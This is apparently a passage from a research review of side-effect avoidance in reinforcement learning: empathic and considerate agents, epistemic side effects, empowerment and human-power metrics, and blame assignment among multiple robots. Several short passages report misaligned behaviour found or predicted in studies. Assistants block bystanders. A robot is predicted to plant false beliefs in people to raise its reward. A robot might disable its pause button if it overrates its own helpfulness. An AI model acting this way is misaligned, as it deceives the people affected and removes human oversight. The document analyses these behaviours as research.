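The second experiment has a robot, a person who moves at random, and nine batteries. For each of them, the first battery they collect is worth 1, the next 0.9, and so on. A robot that takes all nine earns 5.4, while a five–four split earns the two of them 4.0 and 3.4, or 7.4 in total. Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller reward divided by the sum of both, which gives 0 when the robot takes everything and 0.92 for the five–four split. The less selfish robots collected fewer batteries, and equality was highest at w = 0.5, again over five runs per setting. At w = 0.25, the robot ended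 up with fewer batteries than the person.

That last result shows a weakness in the estimate. The robot uses the highest Q in the swapped state, so it assumes the person will make the best use of whatever it leaves behind. A person who wanders at random may never pick up those batteries.

### Different wants and long detours

The robot learned to avoid hitting the cat because it had learned how much a collision harms a robot. If the robot were too heavy for a cat to hurt, Q would not reflect the danger, and the swap would give the robot no reason to be careful. In the battery experiment, the robot's estimate is correct by design, since a battery is worth the same to the person as to the robot. Neither experiment tests what happens when an outcome is worth different amounts to the robot and the other agent.

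Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns a reward for plugging itself into the wall. In the swapped state, a cat's position beside the socket looks valuable to the robot, so it might leave the socket free even though the cat has no use for it. The opposite error is more serious. A robot that has never needed to breathe would not recognize that a person in a room full of smoke is in danger.

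They suggest swapping only negative rewards, because physical harm is bad for many kinds of agent while tastes and tasks vary. This would stop the robot from saving sockets for cats, but it wouldn't help with the smoke. They also suggest learning the other agent's rewards, or letting that agent signal when something very bad has happened to it. The swap also needs work, because they coded it by hand and it used the cat's position even when the robot couldn't see the cat.

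In 2025, Tong and colleagues compared Empathic DQN with their own method in six versions of the world with the water vat, using six random seeds. Empathic DQN freed the trapped person when the vat was close to the robot's shortest route. It did poorly when the rescue required a detour, and it smashed empty vats in its way. Tong and colleagues concluded that Empathic DQN's capacity for empathy was too weak.

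The formula for Q_emp suggests a more specific reason. It counts the person's situation only right after the robot's next move, and it values the rest of the future with Q, which counts only the robot's own reward. If the vat is three steps off the route, the first step towards it delays the robot and leaves the person stuck, so it scores worse than heading for the goal. The swapped value would improve once the robot was beside the vat and could smash it, but the robot never gets there. One step is enough to avoid a collision with a cat, which may be why the problem didn't show up in 2019. Tong and colleagues add their empathy term to the reward, so Q-learning carries the value of a rescue back to the steps that lead to it.

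The method can overestimate values when outcomes depend on chance. When the robot learns its values for the random rewards, each update keeps the higher of the old entry and the new estimate. In a deterministic grid this finds the best possible return, but in a random one a single lucky outcome stays in the table permanently. A robot that once crossed a shaky bridge safely would keep treating the bridge as safe and have no reason to help a person standing on it.

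Empathy does not replace a side-effect penalty either. In the version with an empty vat on the shortest route and nobody in the room to be made worse off, a robot with the empathy term but no penalty left the vat intact in only 0.7 per cent of the final episodes.

### What people know

A person's prospects also depend on what they know. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, a 2022 workshop paper by Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, defines an epistemic side effect as a change to someone's knowledge or beliefs that the task did not call for. If a robot throws out the cake in the fridge, the robot's owner still falsely expects to eat it after dinner. If the robot changes a password, the owner no longer knows how to log in. Even a true belief can do harm. During a pandemic, someone who wrongly thinks the shopping mall is closed is safer than someone whose assistant has told them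 it is open.

An ordinary value function V(s) can't represent this, so Klassen and colleagues use V(h, s), where h is the history of what the person has observed. The history determines what the person will do, and the state determines the results of those actions.

They tested this in five kitchen scenarios, which Klassen and colleagues published again in 2023. The robot that takes account of what the person can observe caused the person no extra loss in any of them. A robot with no auxiliary reward caused a loss in four, and a robot that assumed people can see everything caused one in three. Four of the scenarios involve the rearranged cupboards and the wet-floor sign. In the fifth, a cupboard contains expired food that the person doesn't know about. If the robot leaves the door open, the person sees the food but not that it has expired, and loses 3 points in time spent on it and another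 5 by falling ill. Only the robot that takes account of what the person can observe uses a step to close the door.

The success in all five depends partly on α₂, the weight on the person's return, which was 4.01. The robot loses 4 points if it returns the utensils and the dishes to their separate cupboards. If it puts everything in the cupboard that seems more convenient, the person loses 1 point half the time, or 0.5 on average. If the robot loses only 2 points this way, it saves 2 points by leaving the utensils in the wrong place, and returning them is better only if 0.5 · α₂ is above 2. α₂ would then have to be above 4, which would explain the odd figure of 4.01. With a weight of 1, the same robot would estimate the person's beliefs just as well but still leave the utensils where the person wouldn't look first.

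The robot has a wrong model of the person in only one scenario. It expects someone who can't find the dishes to try the other cupboard, but the person gives up after checking one. The error does no harm because returning everything to its original place suits both kinds of person. In a harder test, the best action would depend on what the robot gets wrong about the person.

In the expired food example, the robot protects the person by keeping them ignorant, and it would earn no more reward by making sure they knew about the food. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has no direct penalty for causing false beliefs, and that it can't easily represent a person whose goal is to find something out. They warn that systems that manage what people know could become oppressive, and give the example of a news app that hides bad news to avoid upsetting its readers.

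The experimenters wrote the people's policies by hand. In the 2022 version, they suggest how a robot could produce these policies. It would sample reward functions that a person might have, use reinforcement learning to learn a policy for each one, and calculate the resulting value functions. This assumes that the person can do the same things as the robot, which was false for the short cook who couldn't easily reach the salt. It also assumes that people pursue their goals as well as possible, so it would never produce the policy of the person who checks a single cupboard.

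### Keeping people's options open

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much a person's actions can influence later states, without guessing what the person wants or believes. Suppose a person on a three-by-three board can move in four directions or stay put. From the centre, the five actions lead to five different cells, so empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls, which leaves three outcomes and 1.58 bits. If crates block every way out, all five actions have the same result and empowerment is 0. When outcomes are partly random, empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between actions and later states, which is how much an observer could learn about the outcome from knowing the action.

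A robot using this measure would have a reason not to park a heavy crate in front of someone's door, because doing so would reduce the empowerment of the person inside. The designer still has to decide whose empowerment counts. In the gridworlds of Yang and colleagues, assistants that maximized only the user's empowerment often reduced the bystander's.

The assistant's behaviour on the worst boards shows how this came about. On one, where it could push boxes but not pull them, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode, while the bystander kept trying to reach it. On another, where it could also pull boxes, it arranged them to form a narrow gap and stood in the gap until the user came that way, though this varied a good deal between runs. The assistant gained nothing from obstructing the bystander. It had no information about where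 anyone wanted to go, so it had no reason to prefer one position over another if the user's empowerment was the same in both.

The assistant that pursued the user's goal didn't block the bystander's goal in this way, but it was the one that learned to freeze the bystander. According to an appendix, this assistant's observations include the user's goal. If so, it learned to freeze the bystander even though it didn't have to guess what the user wanted.

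Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which a bystander must lose empowerment. Consider the actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. If each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least δ, and the assistant takes them more often than the comparison assistant by a total amount η, the resulting loss is at least ηδ. The bystander is worse off overall if ηδ exceeds its gains elsewhere. The condition does little more than add up losses and gains, and it can't be used to predict the outcome on a new board until someone has measured how often the assistant takes such actions.

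The measurements probably miss some of the blocking. The formal definition of empowerment uses the assistant's actual policy over the next three steps. The procedure in the appendix instead tries each of the person's possible first actions while everyone else moves at random, then has everyone, including the person, move at random for two more steps, and records where the person ends up. This measures how cramped the board has become, but it misses blocking by an assistant that steps into a doorway whenever the person approaches, because the calculation has the assistant move at random.

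### Influence over things nobody wants

A person can have high empowerment and still be unable to get anything they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct an example in which a person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. The assistant can either help with the goals, or block them and switch on a board of seven toggles unrelated to the goals.

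| What the assistant does | Courses of events the person can choose between | Empowerment | Goals the person can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the goals, enables the toggles | 512 | 9 bits | None |
| Helps with the goals, freezes the toggles | 13 | 3.70 bits | All four |

With the toggles, the person can flip one of the seven or none on each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible sequences over three steps. With help, the person can reach any of the four goals on any of the three steps, or never reach one, which gives 13 possibilities. An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore chooses the useless board of toggles, and more toggles or more steps would increase the board's advantage.

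Ruiz-Serra and colleagues examine another candidate, goal revelation, which measures how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. It is 0 in the useless world, so it passes this test. But suppose a person has two possible goals, with a button for each, and someone swaps the buttons' wires. The observer can still tell from the outcome which button the person pressed. Goal revelation is therefore 0.9 bits with either wiring, although the person gets what they want 90 per cent of the time with the right wiring and never with the wrong one. They conclude that only a measure of whether people attain their goals can provide a guarantee.

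A less contrived comparison of the measures used 1,000 random one-step worlds, each with 50 states and only one person. Every outcome was a possible goal, and nobody had swapped any wires. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8 per cent of the worlds, compared with the 2 per cent expected from random picks. The two are therefore closely related, but a designer who used one in place of the other would often choose a different state.

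### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, base the robot's reward on goals without asking which goal a person actually has. For every goal the person might have, the robot estimates the probability V that they would attain it if they tried. With the setting used in their experiment, the person's power in bits is

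log₂ Σ V², summed over every possible goal

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, can attain any of four goals with probability ½, which gives log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore rewards the robot for making people's options reliable as well as numerous.

In the gridworld, a person is behind a locked door and a robot can reach the key. The robot's reward treated every open cell as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is good evidence that this kind of reward can produce useful help without guessing the person's goal. The experiment didn't include a bystander, so it didn't test whether the robot would block one person's door to open another's.

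*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which Heitzig and Potham published in 2026, covers several people in theory and leaves the tests to a companion paper. It combines their power as

−log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · power), summed over every person

where a larger ξ gives more protection to whoever has least. Take two people with 1 bit each and ξ = 1. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, that person's term rises to 1, and the total stays above 1 however much power the other person gains. The robot therefore never gains by making this trade.

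The protection weakens when a third person is present. Three people with 1 bit each give a sum of 1.5. If the robot removes one person's last choice and raises the other two to 3 bits (eight options) each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham prove that the last choice is safe if at most 2^ξ − 1 people gain. To protect one person from a trade that benefits fifty others, ξ has to be about 5.7. If a designer sets ξ for a household, a robot using the same value in an office could therefore take away someone's last choice.

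Heitzig and Potham also predict that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another. If two people would cooperate only because each wrongly expects the other to, deceiving them increases the power of both, which increases the robot's reward. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about others and what the robot's own model predicts. This would at least cover one kind of epistemic side effect directly.

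### A high score from a wrong model

All of these rewards depend on the robot's model of other people. If that model is wrong, more training makes the robot better at earning reward under the wrong model, and its score may not reveal the error.

Heitzig and Potham's analysis of menus makes it possible to quantify this. People choose less reliably from long menus. In a standard model, a person picks the option they want from k options with probability eᵇ/(eᵇ + k − 1), where b measures how reliably they choose. With the same formula for power as before, the best menu has about eᵇ − 1 options. If a person's b is 2 but the robot assumes it is 3, the robot offers 19 options, although the best menu for this person has 6.

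| Options offered | Success rate in the robot's model | Power in the robot's model | Actual success rate | Actual power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 1.94 bits | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 29% | 0.69 bits |

The robot raises its own score by almost half a bit when it moves to the longer menu, but the person loses 0.4 bits and gets the wrong thing most of the time. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could favour such convenient errors, which they call "wishful thinking".

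The same kind of error can also prevent people from correcting the robot. In the analysis, the robot usually allows people to pause it, but it may disable the pause button if it calculates that they would lose too much without its help. A robot that overestimates how helpful it is would therefore be more likely to disable the button.

A considerate agent with a list of value functions has a similar problem. In the Peanut kitchen, disinfecting for an allergic cook takes one step more than cleaning. If the designer scores an impossible meal as a loss of 50 and the weights are equal, the robot disinfects only if it puts the chance of an allergic cook above 2 per cent. If its estimate is 1 per cent, it just cleans and leaves. An allergic cook who then walks in loses 50, but the robot has already received its reward, which it calculated from the estimate. Even the worst-case version of the reward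 doesn't protect an allergic cook if the designer never thought of allergies and so left such a cook off the list.

Detecting these errors requires information from outside the model, such as the distress signal Bussmann and colleagues proposed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using records of a system's interactions to compare how often people get what they are pursuing with how often they would get it by chance. This comparison requires knowing what each person was pursuing, which empowerment was meant to make unnecessary. Their formula also gives a positive score to a system that reliably withholds what people want, because its results are also far from chance, though in the wrong direction.

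## Dividing a joint penalty among several agents

Some harm occurs only when several agents act together. A robot carrying a shelf down a narrow warehouse corridor leaves a worker room to get past, but two such robots together don't. If each robot was trained alone, it never encountered this problem in training, and a penalty on its individual effects would be zero. The designer therefore has to penalize the robots jointly and decide how much of the penalty each should bear.

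Planning for all the robots at once would avoid this decision, but the number of joint situations grows too fast. On a grid of 15 by 15 cells, one robot has 225 possible positions, two have 50,625 joint positions, and the number for 25 robots has 59 digits. In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2025) therefore split the joint penalty into one for each robot, so that each can plan alone. They first released the work in 2024 and presented the published version at the robotics conference ICRA in May 2025.

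### From one penalty to many

The RECON algorithm first has each robot compute the best policy for its own task, ignoring side effects. A monitor then computes the joint penalty J(s) in the joint states that result. A joint state s includes every robot's position and what it is carrying.

The algorithm then takes the robots one at a time. For robot i, it considers the reachable joint states in which that robot does something else and all the others stay as they were. These are the robot's counterfactuals. Let Jᵢ be the lowest joint penalty among them, and J* the highest joint penalty possible anywhere. The robot's blame B is then

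bᵢ = ½ · (J* + ε + J(s) − Jᵢ)

Bᵢ = J(s) · bᵢ / Σ b, with the sum taken over every robot

The difference J(s) − Jᵢ is how much robot i could have reduced the harm on its own. It is negative if all of the robot's alternatives would have been worse, so the first line adds J* and halves the result to keep it between 0 and J*. The term ε (0.0001 in the experiments) prevents division by zero. The second line scales the values so that the shares add up to the joint penalty.

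Bᵢ becomes a local penalty, which robot i incurs whenever it is in its own part of that joint state, such as "in this corridor with a large shelf". The robot then plans again. It must do its task as well as before, and it uses the local penalty only to choose among policies that are equally good for the task. There is no β to tune, but a robot will not take even one extra step to avoid a side effect unless the designer allows some slack, meaning a permitted loss on the task, and Rustagi and Saisubramanian allowed none.

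### Two robots in a corridor

In an invented example, robots A and B are carrying shelves through the same corridor. The joint penalty is 10, the highest possible, and ε is small enough to ignore.

| Who could have avoided the harm alone | b for A | b for B | Blame on A | Blame on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Only A | 10 | 5 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the middle row, A could have used a side aisle, which would have lowered the penalty to 0, so b for A is ½ · (10 + 10 − 0) = 10. B had no other way through, so its lowest available penalty is still 10 and its b is ½ · (10 + 10 − 10) = 5. A therefore bears two thirds of the penalty. If the side aisle is just as quick, A will use it from now on and the corridor will be clear. A will use the aisle even when B is nowhere near, because the local penalty depends only on A's own state.

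The first row shows a weakness, because if both robots could have used the side aisle, both have a reason to move there and may block it instead. The blame values describe only the old policies, so they include no penalty for blocking the aisle. Rustagi and Saisubramanian address this by training a predictor on the blame values, using general features such as shelf size and whether the robot is in a narrow corridor. The predicted penalty also applies to places where no harm has happened yet. They considered repeating the whole calculation after each policy change, but this takes more computation and might not improve the policies every time.

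In the middle row, B bears a third of the penalty for something it couldn't help, which is another weakness of the formula. The size of this error depends on J*. If the worst possible penalty elsewhere in the warehouse were 100, b would be 55 for A and 50 for B, and their blame would be 5.24 and 4.76. The robot that could have avoided the harm would then get only slightly more blame than the one that couldn't.

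Robots that are nowhere near the corridor are also assigned some of the blame. Suppose the warehouse has 25 robots, J* is again 10, and both A and B could have avoided the harm. The other 23 can't affect the penalty, so each has a b of 5. Applied as written, the formula gives A and B 0.74 each and the other robots 0.37 each, so the other 23 together receive 85 per cent of the joint penalty. This misattributes blame, but the ranking is right because the two robots in the corridor still have the highest blame. The ranking matters because Rustagi and Saisubramanian use it to choose which robots should change their policies.

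### What a fair split would require

Older work on blame offers a way to split the penalty without this error. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, first assign blame to groups and then divide it among individuals by the Shapley value, a standard tool of cooperative game theory. A robot's Shapley value is the average reduction in the penalty when that robot corrects its behaviour, taken over every order in which the robots could correct theirs one after another. When only A could have avoided the harm, A's value is 10, while B and the robots elsewhere in the warehouse get 0.

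Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because they require finding the best result that each possible group of robots could have achieved, and 25 robots can form more than 33 million groups. RECON, by contrast, examines only one robot's alternatives at a time.

A rule that needs less computation would charge each robot its marginal contribution, J(s) − Jᵢ, without rescaling. But if three robots are in the corridor and any two are enough to block it, no robot can clear it by leaving alone, so the rule would charge none of them. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found the same problem in a test with four agents. Marginal contribution assigned no blame when at least two agents had to change their behaviour to improve the result, and more total blame than there was harm when any one of them could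 have improved it. The Shapley value assigned exactly the right total in every case. RECON also distributes the whole penalty in the three-robot case, 3.33 to each, because of the added J* that causes its other errors.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also proved that no rule can have all four of the properties one might want:

- The shares add up to the whole loss.
- Agents that contribute equally get equal blame.
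- An agent that makes no difference in any group gets none.
- An agent never gets more blame for adopting a policy that improves the joint result while the others keep theirs.

The Shapley value lacks the last property, which turns out to matter when one of the parties is a person.

### Twenty-five robots

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three gridworlds, with five layouts of each. In the first, underwater robots collect chemical samples on a 20-by-20 grid, and they can damage coral when several of them carry samples close to it. The second is a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, in which food must stay away from the garbage bins. The third is the warehouse, where robots carrying shelves in the same narrow corridor get in the way of human workers. The kitchen and the warehouse are 15-by-15 grids. A robot earns 100 for completing its task and loses 1 per step. Its moves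 succeed 80 per cent of the time.

With 25 robots, the researchers varied how many could change their policies, from 10 to 100 per cent, starting with those assigned the most blame. In the underwater and warehouse worlds, changing more than half the robots did not noticeably reduce side effects further. In the kitchen, side effects kept falling steadily as more robots changed. When half the robots changed, the versions of RECON with a trained predictor had lower penalties than all the other methods in the three worlds, and these penalties fell by more than a further 60 per cent when all the robots changed. As the number of robots rose from 10 to 100, computing time grew roughly in proportion.

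This is good evidence that splitting the penalty makes large teams manageable and that the resulting policies do less damage than policies that ignore side effects. The comparisons are weaker evidence for this way of splitting it. One of the other methods tested was the difference reward, an established method that scores an agent by the difference it makes to the joint result. It did no better than ignoring side effects in the kitchen and the warehouse, but the version tested subtracts the penalty in the robot's worst alternative, not its best. If robot A could have waited outside or driven one cell further along the corridor, the worst alternative still has a penalty of 10, and A's blame is 10 − 10 = 0. Rustagi and Saisubramanian call this choice aggressive, but it leaves a robot with almost no blame whenever the robot could have done something equally bad.

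Another competing method was based on the considerate agent of Alamdari and colleagues. Each robot's reward includes the other agents' share of the joint penalty but not its own. Because the method uses no value functions for the other agents, the result is weak evidence about the considerate agent in the kitchen experiments, which had information about what the next cook needed.

The penalties were also not purely joint. They grow with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, because an eleventh robot in a blocked corridor makes little difference. But the formula as written gives a positive penalty for one robot, and the second adds less than the first. One robot could also trigger the penalty in a test with two real robots carrying boxes. According to the project page for *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, that penalty applied when "either or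 both" crossed certain marked spots. A simple rule against carrying shelves through corridors might have done well in these worlds without any counterfactuals. A fairer test would use a penalty that is zero for one robot and include an equal split among the comparison methods.

### Equal shares, or none

A related 2024 study does include an equal split. In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues keep the joint penalty undivided. They put robots that can jointly cause harm into a small group, which learns a table of values for its members' combined actions. At each step, every robot rules out actions that would set back its own task too far, and the robots exchange messages to choose the best combination of the remaining actions.

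In one gridworld, robots push boxes across floors that become noisy when neighbours push at the same time. With six robots, coordination removed about 60 per cent of the side effects, while robots that learned separately from equal shares of the penalty removed about 50 per cent. In a comparison of team sizes, six coordinating robots used on average 2.6 per cent of their permitted loss on the task, against 9.5 per cent for six robots with equal shares. With five robots, the figures were nearly the same (7.3 and 7.5 per cent). An equal split therefore achieves much of the reduction in side effects here, and the added benefit of more sophisticated methods varies from case to case.

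More recent research applies similar counterfactuals to teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) credits each model with the joint reward minus the reward the team would have earned without that model's contribution. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) found a shared reward preferable to such a split. When one model's text is missing, the model that writes the final report gets an unusual input, so the difference in reward partly measures how well it handles the missing text. RECON avoids this problem by changing what a robot does instead of removing the robot. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that a penalty for harming an absent party reduced both the harm and the help that agents gave each other, while counterfactual feedback about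 which change had caused the damage reduced only the harm.

### When one of them is a person

Robots in a warehouse are easier to deal with than people because they cooperate and the designer can change all their policies. The joint penalty is also supplied, although Choudhury and colleagues learn theirs from people approving or rejecting what the robots do, and assume that this feedback contains no errors. Human workers appear only as the reason for the penalty, and none of them moves about the grid or needs to get anywhere.

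RECON also assumes that no robot's actions affect where another robot can go or how well it does its task. Robots can cause harm together, but the kind of interference seen in the Sushi world can't occur.

Suppose B is now a person pushing a trolley, whose behaviour the designer can't change. If only the robot could have avoided the harm, the formula still assigns 3.33 of the blame to the person, and that share doesn't affect anyone's policy. If the person could also have avoided it, the robot's share falls from 6.67 to 5. Given two equally quick routes, the robot would therefore prefer to block someone who could have made way for it rather than someone who couldn't, even if the harm is the same.

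Leaving the person out of the sum doesn't help, because the rescaling is meant to divide blame among several robots, and here only one party can change. With only one robot, the shares reduce to B = J(s), so the robot bears the full penalty of 10 whether or not it could have done anything.

The Shapley value has a different problem. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested it in a gridworld where two agents control the same moving figure. The first has a fixed policy that includes mistakes, and the second can overrule it for a small penalty. Unlike marginal contribution, the Shapley value did not give the second agent the least blame when it had an accurate model of the first. This is because the Shapley value also depends on how well the second agent's policy would work with a partner that had corrected its own behaviour. For example, a robot is right to leave room for a person who always cuts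 a corner, but its detour would be wasteful if the person took the corner properly.

The method then reduces to the difference J(s) − Jᵢ for the robot alone. This has an advantage over comparing the robot with one that does nothing. On the winding road, the best alternative to spilling the coffee is to drive without spilling it, so the robot is still penalized for the spill even though doing nothing would cause a crash.

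But the calculation keeps the person's actions fixed while it varies the robot's, although people react to what a robot does. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) measure the effect of such reactions in a simulated hospital, where a clinician and an AI system treat a patient together. In one failed treatment, they estimate that overriding the AI's advice at a single step would have given an 82 per cent chance of success. They attribute about 46 per cent of that effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest to the change in the patient's condition. These figures can't be estimated from records alone, so the method also needs a causal model and assumptions about how chance enters it. The method explains an outcome after the event and does not train an agent.

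Even with a perfect model of the person, the robot may minimize the joint penalty by getting in their way. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase, which adds a joint penalty of 10, and the robot could have prevented this by shutting the door. The lowest penalty the robot could have reached is 0, so its blame for letting the visitor in is 10. If its blame were measured against doing nothing, it would be 0. To remove the incentive to shut the door, the designer would have to include the visitor's loss of access in the joint penalty and decide how to weigh it against a broken vase.
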